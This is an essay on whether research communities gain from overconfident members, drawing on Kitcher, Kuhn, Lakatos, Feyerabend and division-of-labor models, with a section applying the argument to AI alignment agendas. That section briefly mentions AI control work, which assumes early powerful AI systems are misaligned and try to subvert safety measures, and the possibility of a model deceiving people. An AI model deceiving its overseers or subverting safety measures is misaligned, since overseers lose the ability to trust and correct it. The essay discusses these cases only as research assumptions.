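# Epistemic benefits of overconfident researchers, in science and in AI alignment

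## The claim and the terms it uses

Some philosophers of science argue that a research community can explore a hard problem better when some of its members believe in their own work more than the evidence warrants. Suppose a scientist gives her research program a 60% chance of success when the evidence supports 10%. She is overconfident, and may lose a decade as a result. But if she knew the real odds, she might well drop the program and join everyone else on the most promising one, and then nobody would learn whether hers could have worked.

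The philosopher Thomas Kuhn raised a problem of this kind in the 1970s. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, generalized it by asking whether scientists who each reason well can serve their science badly as a group. By the 1790s, only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still worked on phlogiston, a substance most chemists had once believed burning materials give off. Kitcher agreed with Kuhn that Priestley was probably unreasonable to hold out so long. But he did not think it was bad for chemistry that somebody did, and wrote that "we may be grateful to the stubborn minority".

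Kitcher used the word "stubborn", which leaves open what the stubborn person believes. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* presents an economic model in which overconfidence itself is the useful trait. Most people in the model copy what others do, so their actions reveal nothing about what they privately know. Overconfident people act on their own information, and everyone else can learn from what they do. But they also make more mistakes and drop out more often, so the group does best when only some of its members are overconfident. The best proportion depends on the size of the group, how overconfident those members are and how good the private information is.

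### Credence, calibration and priors

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The scientist's credence in her program is 0.6. Calibration is how closely a person's credences match how often her beliefs turn out true. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) says a person is calibrated at 80% if 80% of the claims in which she is 80% confident are true. People are often miscalibrated. Dorst reports that when 200 test-takers were asked which of two American cities is larger, they were 75% confident on average but got 45% of the answers right.

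Dorst argues that calling those people overconfident takes a further step. Overconfidence is credence higher than the evidence supports, and an observer can count right answers without knowing what the evidence supported. In one of his examples, an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone will draw a coin and toss it ten times. The sensible credence in heads is 60% for every toss. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so a perfectly sensible person is certain to be miscalibrated. Research programs that share an assumption are a little like those ten tosses, since they tend to succeed or fail together. A field's record of failed hopes can therefore look bad even if everyone in it judged the odds well.

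Overconfidence is even harder to detect in one scientist with one program, because there is only one outcome to count. Neither success nor failure would show whether her 60% credence was right. The mistake would become visible only over many cases. If a hundred scientists in her position each said 60% and about ten succeeded, their credences would be about fifty points too high. She also cannot easily see the mistake herself, because, as Dorst notes, anyone whose credences are coherent must expect them to be calibrated.

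A prior is the credence a person holds before seeing the next piece of evidence, and a strong prior takes a lot of evidence to change. Suppose the scientist began at 82% and her colleagues at 25%. An experiment then goes badly, in a way that is three times as likely if the program is unsound as if it is sound. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a credence, lowers the colleagues' credence to 10% and the scientist's to about 60%. Both revisions are correct, so whether she is overconfident depends on whether 82% was a reasonable prior. Philosophers disagree about how much freedom people have in choosing a prior. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior and ask only that people revise it properly. The opening example avoids this question by stipulating that the evidence supports 10%, but scientists in real disputes rarely have such a number.

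### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes them using the example of a ten-question quiz.

- **Overestimation** is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes he got five answers right when he got three.
- **Overplacement** is ranking oneself too high among others. A student thinks she came top when half the class beat her.
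- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. Researchers ask people for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and for a range that they are 90% sure contains it. The ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement usually move in opposite directions as tasks get harder, although researchers had routinely assumed that all three kinds of overconfidence have the same cause. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate it but believe they did better. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students about to take a quiz on native Amazon plants put their chance of beating a fellow student at 6% on average.

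Their explanation doesn't involve vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when guessing about others. Suppose a student expected everyone to score about five on a quiz, but it turns out to be so hard that she and everyone else in the class score two. She has some sense of how badly it went, so she might guess three for herself. She knows less about how the others did, so she might guess four for them. She has overestimated her score and underplaced herself by reasoning sensibly from what she knew.

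Research on an open problem is about as hard as tasks get, so if the quiz pattern carried over, scientists would overrate their own chances and overrate their rivals' chances even more. That is a guess, since a scientist chose her program and may have built it, whereas nobody chooses a quiz. Still, it shows why overestimation alone is not enough for the argument. A scientist who gives her own program a 60% chance and the favorite 80% is optimistic about the whole field but has good reason to switch to the favorite. To stay away from the crowd, she has to rank her program above the alternatives, which is closer to overplacement. To stay after several bad results, she also needs something like overprecision, because a person who is too sure of her estimate gives too little weight to each new result.

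### Programs, pursuit and alignment agendas

A research program is a line of work built on shared assumptions and methods, such as phlogiston chemistry. Pursuit means working on an approach, whether or not one believes that it is true or will succeed. Kitcher, who took this distinction between pursuit and belief from the philosopher Larry Laudan, considered whether it solves the puzzle, since every scientist could believe the best-supported theory while some worked on another. He objected that a scientist who wants true beliefs for herself seems to have reason to work on the best-supported theory too, because working from a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more false beliefs. Working on a less-supported theory starts to look rational only when she sees herself as part of a community with a shared goal. If scientists do think that way, pursuit without belief is a rival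 explanation for the variety of research that others attribute to overconfidence.

AI alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which received feedback from more than 100 researchers, officials and others, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour. AI safety research is broader and includes measuring risks, monitoring systems after release and preparing society for failures. Alignment researchers usually call a research program an agenda. Arb Research, a group that reviews technical safety work every year, sorted the work from the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* describes an agenda as spanning several papers and organizations, which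 may be linked by similar methods, similar aims "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are tightly organized, such as the AI company Anthropic's work on circuits, the working parts inside a neural network. The largest agenda without a leader is "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting a model by correcting its output, which Arb roughly estimates occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff.

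### The argument in six premises

With these terms in hand, the argument for overconfident researchers runs as follows.

1. On hard problems, a community does better if it spreads its effort over several approaches for a time.
2. Calibrated researchers, each choosing alone, bunch too soon on the approach that looks best.
3. Researchers who are overconfident in their own programs spread out and persist.
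4. No cheaper arrangement gives the same spread.
5. The false beliefs do less harm than the spread does good.
6. AI alignment research meets these conditions.

If all six hold, alignment research gains from having some people in it who think better of their own agendas than they should.

Premises 1 and 2 concern accurate reasoners and do not mention overconfidence. Kitcher illustrates them with a fable. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence favors phlogiston over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two numbers. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, the entire profession switches as soon as the news arrives, although the evidence has hardly changed. Kitcher calls this a badly run community. The premises contain two important qualifications. Researchers should stay spread across approaches only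 "for a time", because once tests have separated a good approach from a bad one, further work on the bad one is waste. They also choose "alone", because a group that could agree to divide the work would not need anyone's errors. Much of the formal evidence on both premises comes from simulated communities that face a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose success rates can be learned only by trying them.

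Under Premise 3, overconfidence both sends researchers in different directions and keeps them there. It sends them in different directions only if their errors differ. Twenty researchers who all overrate the same fashionable program will crowd onto it faster than calibrated ones would.

A numerical example helps clarify premise 4. Suppose the favorite program has a 50% chance of solving the problem and so many people working on it that one more makes no difference. The scientist's own program has a true chance of 10%, and the two succeed or fail independently. If she stays with her program, the community's chance of a solution rises from 50% to 55%. That gain comes entirely from her work and would be the same whatever she believed about the program's chances. Her false belief helps only by getting her to do the work. So the premise has to hold when her false belief is compared with every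 other way of getting her to do it, such as a funder who sets money aside for long shots, a career structure that rewards people for trying them, or her own willingness to spend ten years on something she expects to fail.

Her belief also does harm, which is the subject of premise 5. Students may follow her because of it, and funders may give her as much money as a program with a 60% chance of success deserves. The harm grows with the size of her error and the number of people who believe her, while the five points do not change.

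Premise 6 makes several claims. One is that no approach to alignment has yet earned everyone's effort, which some people in the field would readily grant. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay on the variety of alignment work, values what different researchers are attempting but judges that "None of these approaches looks good enough on its own", so it prizes the variety without being overconfident about any part of it. Another claim is that researchers' bets differ, and the assumptions that Arb Research lists suggest that they do. The case for iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that today's language models are not very dangerous and that a model would find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Work on AI control supposes instead that early powerful systems are misaligned and are trying to subvert safety measures, and looks for ways to get useful work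 out of them anyway. A control researcher can suppose this as a precaution without believing it, whereas someone who stakes a system's safety on iterative alignment needs its assumptions to be true.

The claim in premise 6 that is hardest to defend is that premise 5 also holds for alignment, so that false beliefs about an alignment agenda do no more harm than good. A chemist who overrated phlogiston mostly wasted his own time, but a researcher who overrates an alignment method may also overrate the safety of a system it helped produce, and may advise a company to release that system. Testing the system first would catch some such errors, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests are in general not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

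## Tenacity: why Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Feyerabend defended stubborn scientists

Long before anyone simulated a research community, philosophers of science argued that scientists should not drop a theory the first time it fails. Tenacity means continuing to work on and defend a research program despite evidence against it, whatever one believes about its chances of success. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) collects the best-known exchange on the subject, which grew out of a 1965 conference in London. Karl Popper, who held that science advances when scientists try to refute their own theories, thought they needed a little tenacity, while Thomas Kuhn thought they needed a great deal. Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend each tried to combine the two views.

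Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Feyerabend are obvious sources for a defense of overconfident researchers, but most of their arguments justify only pursuing a theory or defending it in public, not believing it.

### Why early refutations are unreliable

Lakatos imagined a physicist, working before Einstein, who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. When the planet strays from that path, the physicist suggests that an unseen second planet is pulling on it, rather than that Newton was wrong. Astronomers spend three years building a telescope large enough to see the second planet, and find nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, so they send up a satellite, which finds no cloud. The physicist next suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Any of these discoveries would have been a triumph for Newton's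 theory, but each failure is counted only against the latest guess.

The physicist's logic is sound, though he may seem to be making excuses. Newton's laws alone aren't enough to predict where a planet will be. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that no other body is nearby and that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of the laws or assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

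How much a failed test should count against a theory depends on how much one trusts the auxiliary assumptions behind the test. Suppose an astronomer gives a new theory a credence of 40% and, independently, thinks there is a 30% chance that all the assumptions are right. For simplicity, suppose the test succeeds if the theory and the assumptions are all correct and fails otherwise. Before the test, she gave 60% to the theory being wrong and 28% to the theory being right but an assumption being wrong. If the test fails, only those possibilities remain, so her credence in the theory should fall to 28/88, or about 32%. If she had been 95% sure of the assumptions, the same failure would have lowered her credence to about 3%.

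Feyerabend argued that new theories usually start with weak auxiliary assumptions, because a basic theory and the sciences needed to test it are often "out of phase". To test Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves, astronomers needed to know how motion affects objects on a moving Earth, what the atmosphere does to light and how far to trust what they saw through a telescope. Nobody could have expected all that knowledge to arrive with Copernicus's theory. Experimenters also make mistakes. When the physicist D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, a famous attempt to detect the Earth's motion through space, his results conflicted with the original, and it took about twenty-five years to explain them satisfactorily. Feyerabend thought it would be suspicious if all the available evidence supported a single theory, even a true one.

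This is a strong argument for patience, and it works for a perfectly calibrated scientist. The astronomer who carries on at 32% hasn't deceived herself. The argument also weakens as a field matures, because once researchers have good independent reasons to trust their instruments, they can no longer blame the instruments for every failure.

### Defending a theory without believing it

In his contribution to the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, Popper wrote that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. In 1975 he added that old theories need tenacious defenders too, since otherwise rivals would replace them without a real contest. Other philosophers later tested this idea in simulated communities.

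Popper wants scientists to defend a theory by looking for the best answer to each objection before they abandon it, much as a court wants a lawyer to make the best case for a client. A lawyer can do that while privately expecting to lose. Popper didn't discuss the psychological question of whether scientists can defend a theory for ten years while expecting it to fail.

Lakatos gave the same idea a more definite structure. In his account, a research program has a "hard core" of claims that its members agree to protect. The core of Newton's program was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and when a prediction fails, the members change something in the belt. The core is irrefutable only because the members have decided to treat it that way, and they can follow that decision whatever their credence in the core.

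A program also has a plan for improving its models, which Lakatos used to explain why good theorists ignore much of the evidence against those models. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed sun. His own third law rules this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun. So he let both revolve around their common center of gravity, then added more planets, gave the bodies a size, and later allowed the planets to pull on one another. Lakatos remarked that Newton must have been fully aware of the "blatant falsity" of his early versions. Newton was tenacious about the program but believed none of the models he was working on, so he would have learned very little from counterexamples to them.

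Another of Lakatos's examples supports this reading less well. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements did not fit. In Lakatos's telling, Prout knew this and blamed impure samples, and his followers set out to overhaul the techniques of chemical analysis. Lakatos admits in a footnote that the real Prout denied there were any anomalies and claimed, for instance, that the atomic weight of chlorine was exactly 36, when it is about 35.5. Lakatos called his version a "rational reconstruction", meaning the story as it would have gone if everyone had acted for good reasons. He showed that a scientist could have pursued Prout's program while knowing about the anomalies. But Prout himself seems to have been able to pursue it because he was wrong about the evidence, which is closer to what the defenders of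 overconfidence have in mind.

### Dogma as a shared discipline

Kuhn defended more stubbornness than Popper or Lakatos did. His 1963 essay "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" argued that a mature science makes progress because its scientists are committed to a framework, which he called a paradigm. Feyerabend quoted the essay's central reason, that "nature is vastly too complex to be explored even approximately at random". With a framework, scientists know which questions are worth asking and what an answer would look like. They are also confident that an answer exists, so they are willing to spend years on a small, difficult puzzle. Kuhn called this work "normal science", and wrote that when an experiment in it fails, "only the practitioner is blamed, not his tools".

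In this argument, dogma also helps to bring about its own end. Scientists who take a theory for granted work it out in such detail that they eventually find where it fails, while people who are always questioning the foundations never get that far. Kindi, in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, contrasts this with the more familiar view that originality comes from independence and an open mind. Popper was not persuaded, and described the normal scientist as a badly taught victim of indoctrination.

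On Kuhn's account, the scientist does have to believe in her framework, or at least stop doubting it. If she began every morning by estimating the chance that it was mistaken, she might not have the patience to solve its puzzles. But Kuhn's dogma is a whole field's confidence in one shared framework, and it keeps researchers working within that framework. This makes it a poor model for the overconfident scientist of the previous section, because someone who backs a rival framework has to resist this kind of commitment in her colleagues.

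In 1963 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended that pressure, even though he had suffered from it. As a young man he had proposed a theory of adsorption, the way gases stick to solid surfaces, and most chemists rejected it for decades before it gained acceptance. He argued that no scientist can check more than a small part of what she relies on, so a field has to trust its settled opinion and reject most claims that contradict it, or it would be overwhelmed by mistaken ones. He asked ordinary scientists to trust their colleagues' judgment, sometimes even against apparently good evidence. In his view, science can allow only limited dissent, and dissenters run serious risks. If he was right, a dissenter needs some unusual source of persistence, and overconfidence is one candidate.

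### Why scientists should hold out for different lengths of time

Feyerabend objected that if all the scientists in a field are committed to one framework, as in Kuhn's account, it is unclear where the rivals that eventually replace it come from. His own answer was to combine tenacity with what he called proliferation, the constant invention of alternatives. He defined tenacity as choosing the theory that promises the most fruitful results and sticking to it through considerable difficulties. Scientists who follow that rule won't give up a theory because of awkward facts alone, so without some other reason to drop it they would keep it forever. A rival theory can provide that reason by making the old theory's difficulties look more serious and offering a way to solve them. The rival is then the more promising theory, so scientists who follow the rule of tenacity should switch to it.

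Feyerabend thought physics had actually worked this way. In the nineteenth century, mechanics, the theory of heat and the theory of electromagnetism rested on incompatible ideas. Each had committed supporters, and the conflicts among the three theories led to relativity and quantum theory. He drew the optimistic conclusion that everyone may follow his own inclinations and science will profit.

That comes close to the argument for overconfidence, since it lets scientists be as partisan as they like and relies on competition to correct them. But Feyerabend's scheme also depends on scientists being willing to switch when a better theory appears. False confidence therefore helps at first, by producing more rival theories, but does damage later, because a scientist who overrates her own program will be slow to see that a rival has become more promising, or may never see it.

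In his reply in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, Kuhn gave a different explanation of where rivals come from. Scientists agree that a good theory should be accurate, simple and broad in scope, but they weigh these values differently, so they reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Kuhn's critics saw this as a weakness in his account of science, but he thought it was a strength, and asked how else the group could "hedge its bets". He pointed out that there would be no revolutions unless some scientists judged that a theory had broken down. But most such judgments turn out to be wrong, and if everybody made them together, nobody would be left to find the solution that the old theory usually has. He thought every scientist should have a limit to the failure she will tolerate, and that this limit should vary from one scientist to another. He developed the point in a 1977 essay, arguing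 that a rule which gave every scientist the same answer would leave nobody to test new theories while they were still weak.

This may be the most useful of the classical arguments for understanding overconfidence, because it explains how a community can spread its effort even when each member is reasonable. Two scientists can weigh simplicity against accuracy differently without either exaggerating her chances. Kuhn also considered a more direct method, in which a field would calculate the probability of each theory and assign a matching share of its members to work on it. He mentioned this only to dismiss it as absurd, with no argument beyond a passing reference to human motivation. Yet premise 4 has to rule out this sort of arrangement.

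Rowbottom argues in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science* that both men were wrong to expect every scientist to do the same job. Some members of a group can attack the dominant theory while others develop it, and the question is what the balance should be. Kuhn partly anticipated this view in his remark about different levels of tolerance. The philosopher David Hull later extended the idea by treating rationality itself as a property of scientific groups.

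### The missing time limit

Popper said only that the amount of dogmatism should be limited, not how many refutations a scientist may ignore before she should stop defending her theory. *Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism* objects that he had no objective measure of the right amount, so nothing in his philosophy prevents the dogmatism from spreading.

Lakatos seemed to have a better answer. He called a program progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true at least occasionally, and degenerating if researchers only patch it up after each failure. One of his examples is Niels Bohr's early quantum theory. Its formula for the light that certain molecules emit contained the term *m*² and didn't fit the measurements. Bohr's followers replaced *m*² with *m*(*m*+1), which did fit, but they had no independent reason for the change. By the mid-1920s the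 program had collected many such repairs, and wave mechanics soon overtook it.

But a degenerating program can recover. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of particles, lagged behind a rival for decades before a successful account of Brownian motion in 1905 put it ahead. Lakatos therefore wanted young programs to have shelter "for a while", and he allowed any program a few defeats. Feyerabend objected that without a time limit these standards give no practical guidance, because a bad stretch may come just before a long advance. He also argued that any limit would be arbitrary, asking "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

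Lakatos replied in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions" (1971). He accepted that there was no date by which a scientist must abandon a degenerating program. She may rationally stay with it even after a rival has overtaken it, provided she admits how badly it is doing. He wrote that it is fine to play a risky game, but "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He added that journals should refuse to publish papers by scientists who stay with degenerating programs, and foundations should refuse to fund their work.

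The second half of this reply only passes the problem to editors and funders, who must now decide when a program has been failing for too long. Feyerabend could ask them the same question. The first half is more successful, and it also means that Lakatos can't be used to defend overconfidence. He lets a scientist work for as long as she likes on something she knows is unlikely to succeed, but not tell herself that the odds are good. The astronomer in the example may carry on at odds of 32%, or even 3%, as long as she doesn't keep saying they are 40%.

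His conditions might be hard to meet, though, because they require someone to spend years on a failing program, without money or publications, while keeping an honest count of its failures. Some people could do this, but if there are too few of them, a community that wants to explore programs that will probably fail may have to rely on people who count failures less honestly.

### Peirce's case against tenacity

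The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had attacked tenacity almost a century earlier, in his 1877 essay "The Fixation of Belief", though he meant something narrower than Feyerabend's principle. Peirce's tenacious person settles on a belief, repeats it to himself and turns away from anything that might disturb it. Peirce granted that this method is simple and direct and can bring peace of mind, but he thought it would fail in practice because people are social. Eventually the tenacious person notices that others hold different beliefs which are as good as his, and he becomes less confident. Unless people live as hermits, they have to settle beliefs as a community, and Peirce thought this required a method in which the facts determine what people believe.

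His criticism mostly doesn't apply to Popper, Lakatos and Feyerabend, who wanted scientists to keep working on a theory but didn't tell them how strongly to believe it. Peirce said in an 1898 lecture that belief in the full sense has no place in science, since a scientist accepts a claim provisionally and should be ready to drop it. Someone with that attitude could still spend years on an unlikely hypothesis.

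The criticism does apply to the scientist who gives her program 60% when the evidence supports 10%. It also raises a practical problem for anyone who hopes to benefit from her mistake. The argument for overconfidence depends on a community full of people who disagree, but if Peirce was right about human nature, meeting them weakens her confidence. She could protect it by listening to her rivals less, but then she would be slower to learn when one of them had found the answer.

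## The division of cognitive labor: why truth-seekers may crowd onto one approach

The argument for overconfidence assumes that well-calibrated scientists would leave some promising approaches untried. Kitcher showed how this could happen with a story about chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can work from X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. The chemists are rational, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure because only model-building could have revealed it.

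The chemists judged the odds correctly. If they made a mistake, it was following the rule "work on the approach you think most likely to succeed". A small numerical example helps show what is lost by following that rule and what a better rule would be.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B, and at most one of the two is right. The evidence supports a credence of 60% in A and 30% in B, and all ten researchers have these credences. If an approach is right, each person working on it has an independent 50% chance of finding the answer. An approach with n researchers therefore succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) if it is A and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) if it is B. Since A and B can't both succeed, the community's chance of finding the answer is the sum of their probabilities of success.

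| Researchers on A / B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Community gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 9 / 1 | 59.9% | 15.0% | 74.9% |
| 8 / 2 | 59.8% | 22.5% | 82.3% |
| 7 / 3 | 59.5% | 26.3% | 85.8% |
| 6 / 4 | 59.1% | 28.1% | 87.2% |
| 5 / 5 | 58.1% | 29.1% | 87.2% |
| 0 / 10 | 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

If everyone follows the chemists' rule, all ten work on A and the community has about a 60% chance of finding an answer. Moving four of them to B raises that chance to about 87%. The move lowers A's chance of success by less than one percentage point, because six people are nearly as likely as ten to find an answer using A. Adding more people to A could never raise its chance above 60%, because there is a 40% chance that A is wrong.

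Researchers can get from the top of the table to the best split without any false beliefs. Suppose a researcher wants the community to find the answer, and nine colleagues are already working on A. If she joins them, she raises the community's chance by 0.06 percentage points. If she works on B, she raises it by 15 points, even though she still thinks A is twice as likely to be right. Colleagues who reason the same way follow her until six researchers are left on A and another move would not raise the community's chance. All ten have the same accurate credences throughout, so the crowding came from the rule of working on the approach one believes in, not from calibration.

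Kitcher was aware of this solution and called scientists who would act on it "altruistically rational", an ideal he thought quite different from what philosophers had usually meant by rationality. He also considered a scientist who counts her colleagues and then joins whichever approach would have the better chance with her on it. In the example she would always choose A, because A has a 30% chance with one person and B can't quite reach 30% with ten. Knowing what everyone else is doing is therefore not enough, and she would also need to consider how much difference she would make by joining each approach.

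Premise 2, that calibrated researchers who choose alone will bunch too soon, therefore holds only for researchers who don't ask that question or can't answer it. An overconfident minority would also solve the problem for them. If four of the ten wrongly ranked B above A and then followed the chemists' rule, the community's chance would be the same 87%. But those four would have to misjudge the odds badly, since the evidence makes A twice as likely as B, and roughly the right number of people would have to make the mistake. If all ten made it, the community's chance would fall to 30%.

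### When a split is worth having

The example makes splitting look very attractive, partly because of the numbers in it. For return functions of this shape, in which each extra person adds less than the one before, Kitcher worked out the best allocation in general. If N people are available, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the most that the two methods could achieve with unlimited help, and *k* measures how quickly the methods respond to extra people, the best number to put on the stronger method is

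N/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/2*k*.

In the example this comes to 5.5, which is why a six-four split ties with a five-five split. When the formula gives N or more, everyone should work on the stronger method. That happens if there are few researchers, if the methods respond slowly, or if one method is far more promising than the other.

The gain from dividing scientists between programs can also be small. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* gives an example with 100 scientists and two programs that could both succeed. With n people, the stronger program succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) and the weaker one with probability n/(n + 50). The best split is 70 to 30, but it gives a 92% chance of at least one success, compared with 91% if everybody joins the stronger program. With enough people, the stronger program is almost certain to succeed, so the weaker one adds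 little. Dividing the scientists is worth much more when the stronger program may fail no matter how many people join it.

Rival theories raise a further difficulty, because a community that divides its effort may be slower to develop the true one. In Kitcher's version, the community gains *u*₁ if everyone works on the true theory from the start and loses the same amount if everyone works on the false one. If it gives both theories a proper trial and one of them overcomes its problems, it gains a smaller amount, *u*₂. Dividing the work is better when

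*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁,

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of the two theories and *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it.

Suppose *u*₂ is half of *u*₁. In the phlogiston fable, where the evidence was split 0.51 to 0.49, dividing the work is better as long as *p* is above 4%. At 0.6 to 0.4, *p* has to be above 40%, and at 0.8 to 0.2 no value of *p* is high enough. So this model strongly supports having a large dissenting group when the evidence is nearly balanced, but not when the group's theory has a 10% chance. The model is less informative about a single holdout, whose absence would hardly slow anyone else down.

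### Working for credit

Kitcher then imagined a neighboring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists". They work on the molecule only because whoever discovers its structure will win a prize. Everyone using the successful method is equally likely to make the discovery, so a chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

In the ten-person example, each researcher has about a 6% chance of the prize if all ten work on A. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 15% chance. Others follow until seven are on A, with an 8.5% chance each, and three are on B, with 8.75% each. Nobody else moves, because a fourth person on B would lower each person's chance there to 7%. The community ends up with an 86% chance of finding an answer, almost as high as with the best split, although none of its members cares about finding one.

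In the simplest cases, the egoists divide among the methods roughly in proportion to each method's probability of success. Kuhn had dismissed as absurd the idea that a field might assign its members to theories this way, but Kitcher's chemists come close to this division without anyone assigning them.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens used a similar model to explain a real custom. Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, and her competitors get little or nothing, which seems hard on those who came close and may have worked just as well. Strevens argued that society gains nothing when a discovery is repeated, and that the rule sends scientists roughly where they are most useful. A scientist choosing a program has to consider how likely it is to win and how many people would share the credit, so she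 has a reason to avoid a crowded favorite.

Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they raise their own program's chance of success. The priority rule makes a weak program less attractive than Marge does, because the program might succeed and still come second. More scientists therefore join the strong program, though some still choose the weak one. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017) explains that this is why Strevens considered the priority rule more efficient than a scheme that rewards every program for its expected value.

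Even in Kitcher's models, competition for credit doesn't always spread researchers well across approaches, because some approaches need a critical mass of people before they have much chance. Suppose 100 researchers are working on A, which has a 60% chance of success, so each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. B could reach 30% with twenty people but, on one of Kitcher's curves, has only about a 0.2% chance with one, so nobody competing for the prize would move there alone. If five people moved together, B would have a chance of nearly 5%, and each of the five would have about 0.9%. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can take their students with them may make a science more flexible. A researcher who was overconfident about B would move there alone, but she would add very little unless she could persuade others to join her.

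### What scientists would need to know

Credit-seekers and researchers who weigh their own contribution both have to know how crowded each approach is. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They simulated 500 scientists, who earned credit under Marge, choosing between two equally valuable projects. One project was harder and needed more people to reach its full potential. When all the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, most chose the harder project, which was the right choice with so many people available.

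Muldoon and Weisberg then scattered the scientists at random across a surface and let each one see only colleagues within a certain distance. When that distance fell to half of what a scientist needed to see everyone, the majority switched to the easier project. Below about 30%, nobody worked on the harder project. This happened because scientists who could see only a few colleagues thought the easier project still needed more people.

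In another set of simulations, the scientists could see which project everyone had chosen but disagreed about how easy the projects were. Their estimates were right on average, yet up to 12% of them ended up on the wrong project. With 500 scientists, too many always chose the easier project. This counts against the idea that scattered misjudgments will spread a community well across projects.

The result changed when Muldoon and Weisberg combined the two problems. At some short distances, disagreement improved the allocation, because scientists who underestimated the difficulty of the harder project worked on it when their limited view would otherwise have kept them away. Muldoon and Weisberg saw nothing of epistemic interest in two distortions canceling out. Still, this is the closest their simulations come to a benefit from overconfidence, and it depended on the scientists also having a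 limited view.

A credit system also has to reward the right people. The sociologist James Sakoda published computer models of segregation one issue before the economist Thomas Schelling did in the same journal, but social scientists speak of the Schelling model because Schelling's version became much better known. Rubin and Schneider simulated a community in which news of discoveries travels through personal contacts, so well-connected scientists are more likely to get the credit. Newcomers chose programs partly by where people from their own social group had recently received credit. The community began with the best possible split between programs but quickly moved away from it. Strevens later studied how the priority rule can go wrong, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

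### Mavericks on a landscape

In 2009 Weisberg and Muldoon published a different kind of model, in which scientists know very little about the field as a whole. The model represents a research topic as a landscape. Each point is an approach, which combines a question, methods and background theory, and its height represents the importance of what that approach can reveal. The landscape is flat except for two smooth hills. The simulated scientists start on the flat part and look for higher ground nearby. "Followers" prefer points that others have already visited, while "mavericks" avoid them.

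Weisberg and Muldoon found that mavericks greatly improved the community's performance, and that a community of mavericks alone did better than a mixture. In 2015, Alexander and colleagues showed that some of the central results came from programming errors. Thoma argued the same year that other search rules, which fit the behavior of real scientists just as well, led to clearly different outcomes. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2016) objected that the model's two smooth hills make research too easy. On a more realistic landscape, scientists could get stuck at the top of a low hill, where every small change makes their approach worse. His simulations suggest that a mixture of learning styles helps only when the problem is hard enough.

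At most, these models support exploring where others haven't been. Their mavericks have no credences, so they can't be overconfident. A real scientist would need some reason to behave like a maverick, and credit is an obvious candidate. In *The Credit Incentive to Be a Maverick*, Heesen (2019) modeled scientists who must trade off a project's impact against its speed and its chance of success, where mavericks choose high impact at high risk. Scientists who simply maximized their credit did not form particularly effective communities.

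Other factors may also influence how researchers divide themselves among approaches. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points to institutions inside and outside science, such as funders. Kitcher suggested that perseverance, personal investment and national loyalty might also help spread researchers out. Overconfidence could belong on his list, but his models give no reason to favor it over the others.

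### Who checks what everyone believes?

The priority rule is especially bad at getting people to check accepted results. Scientists get credit when they publish, usually before anyone has repeated the experiment, and those who repeat it later get little. Romero reports that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with only 11%. Other researchers had cited the papers that failed to replicate about as often as the ones that replicated.

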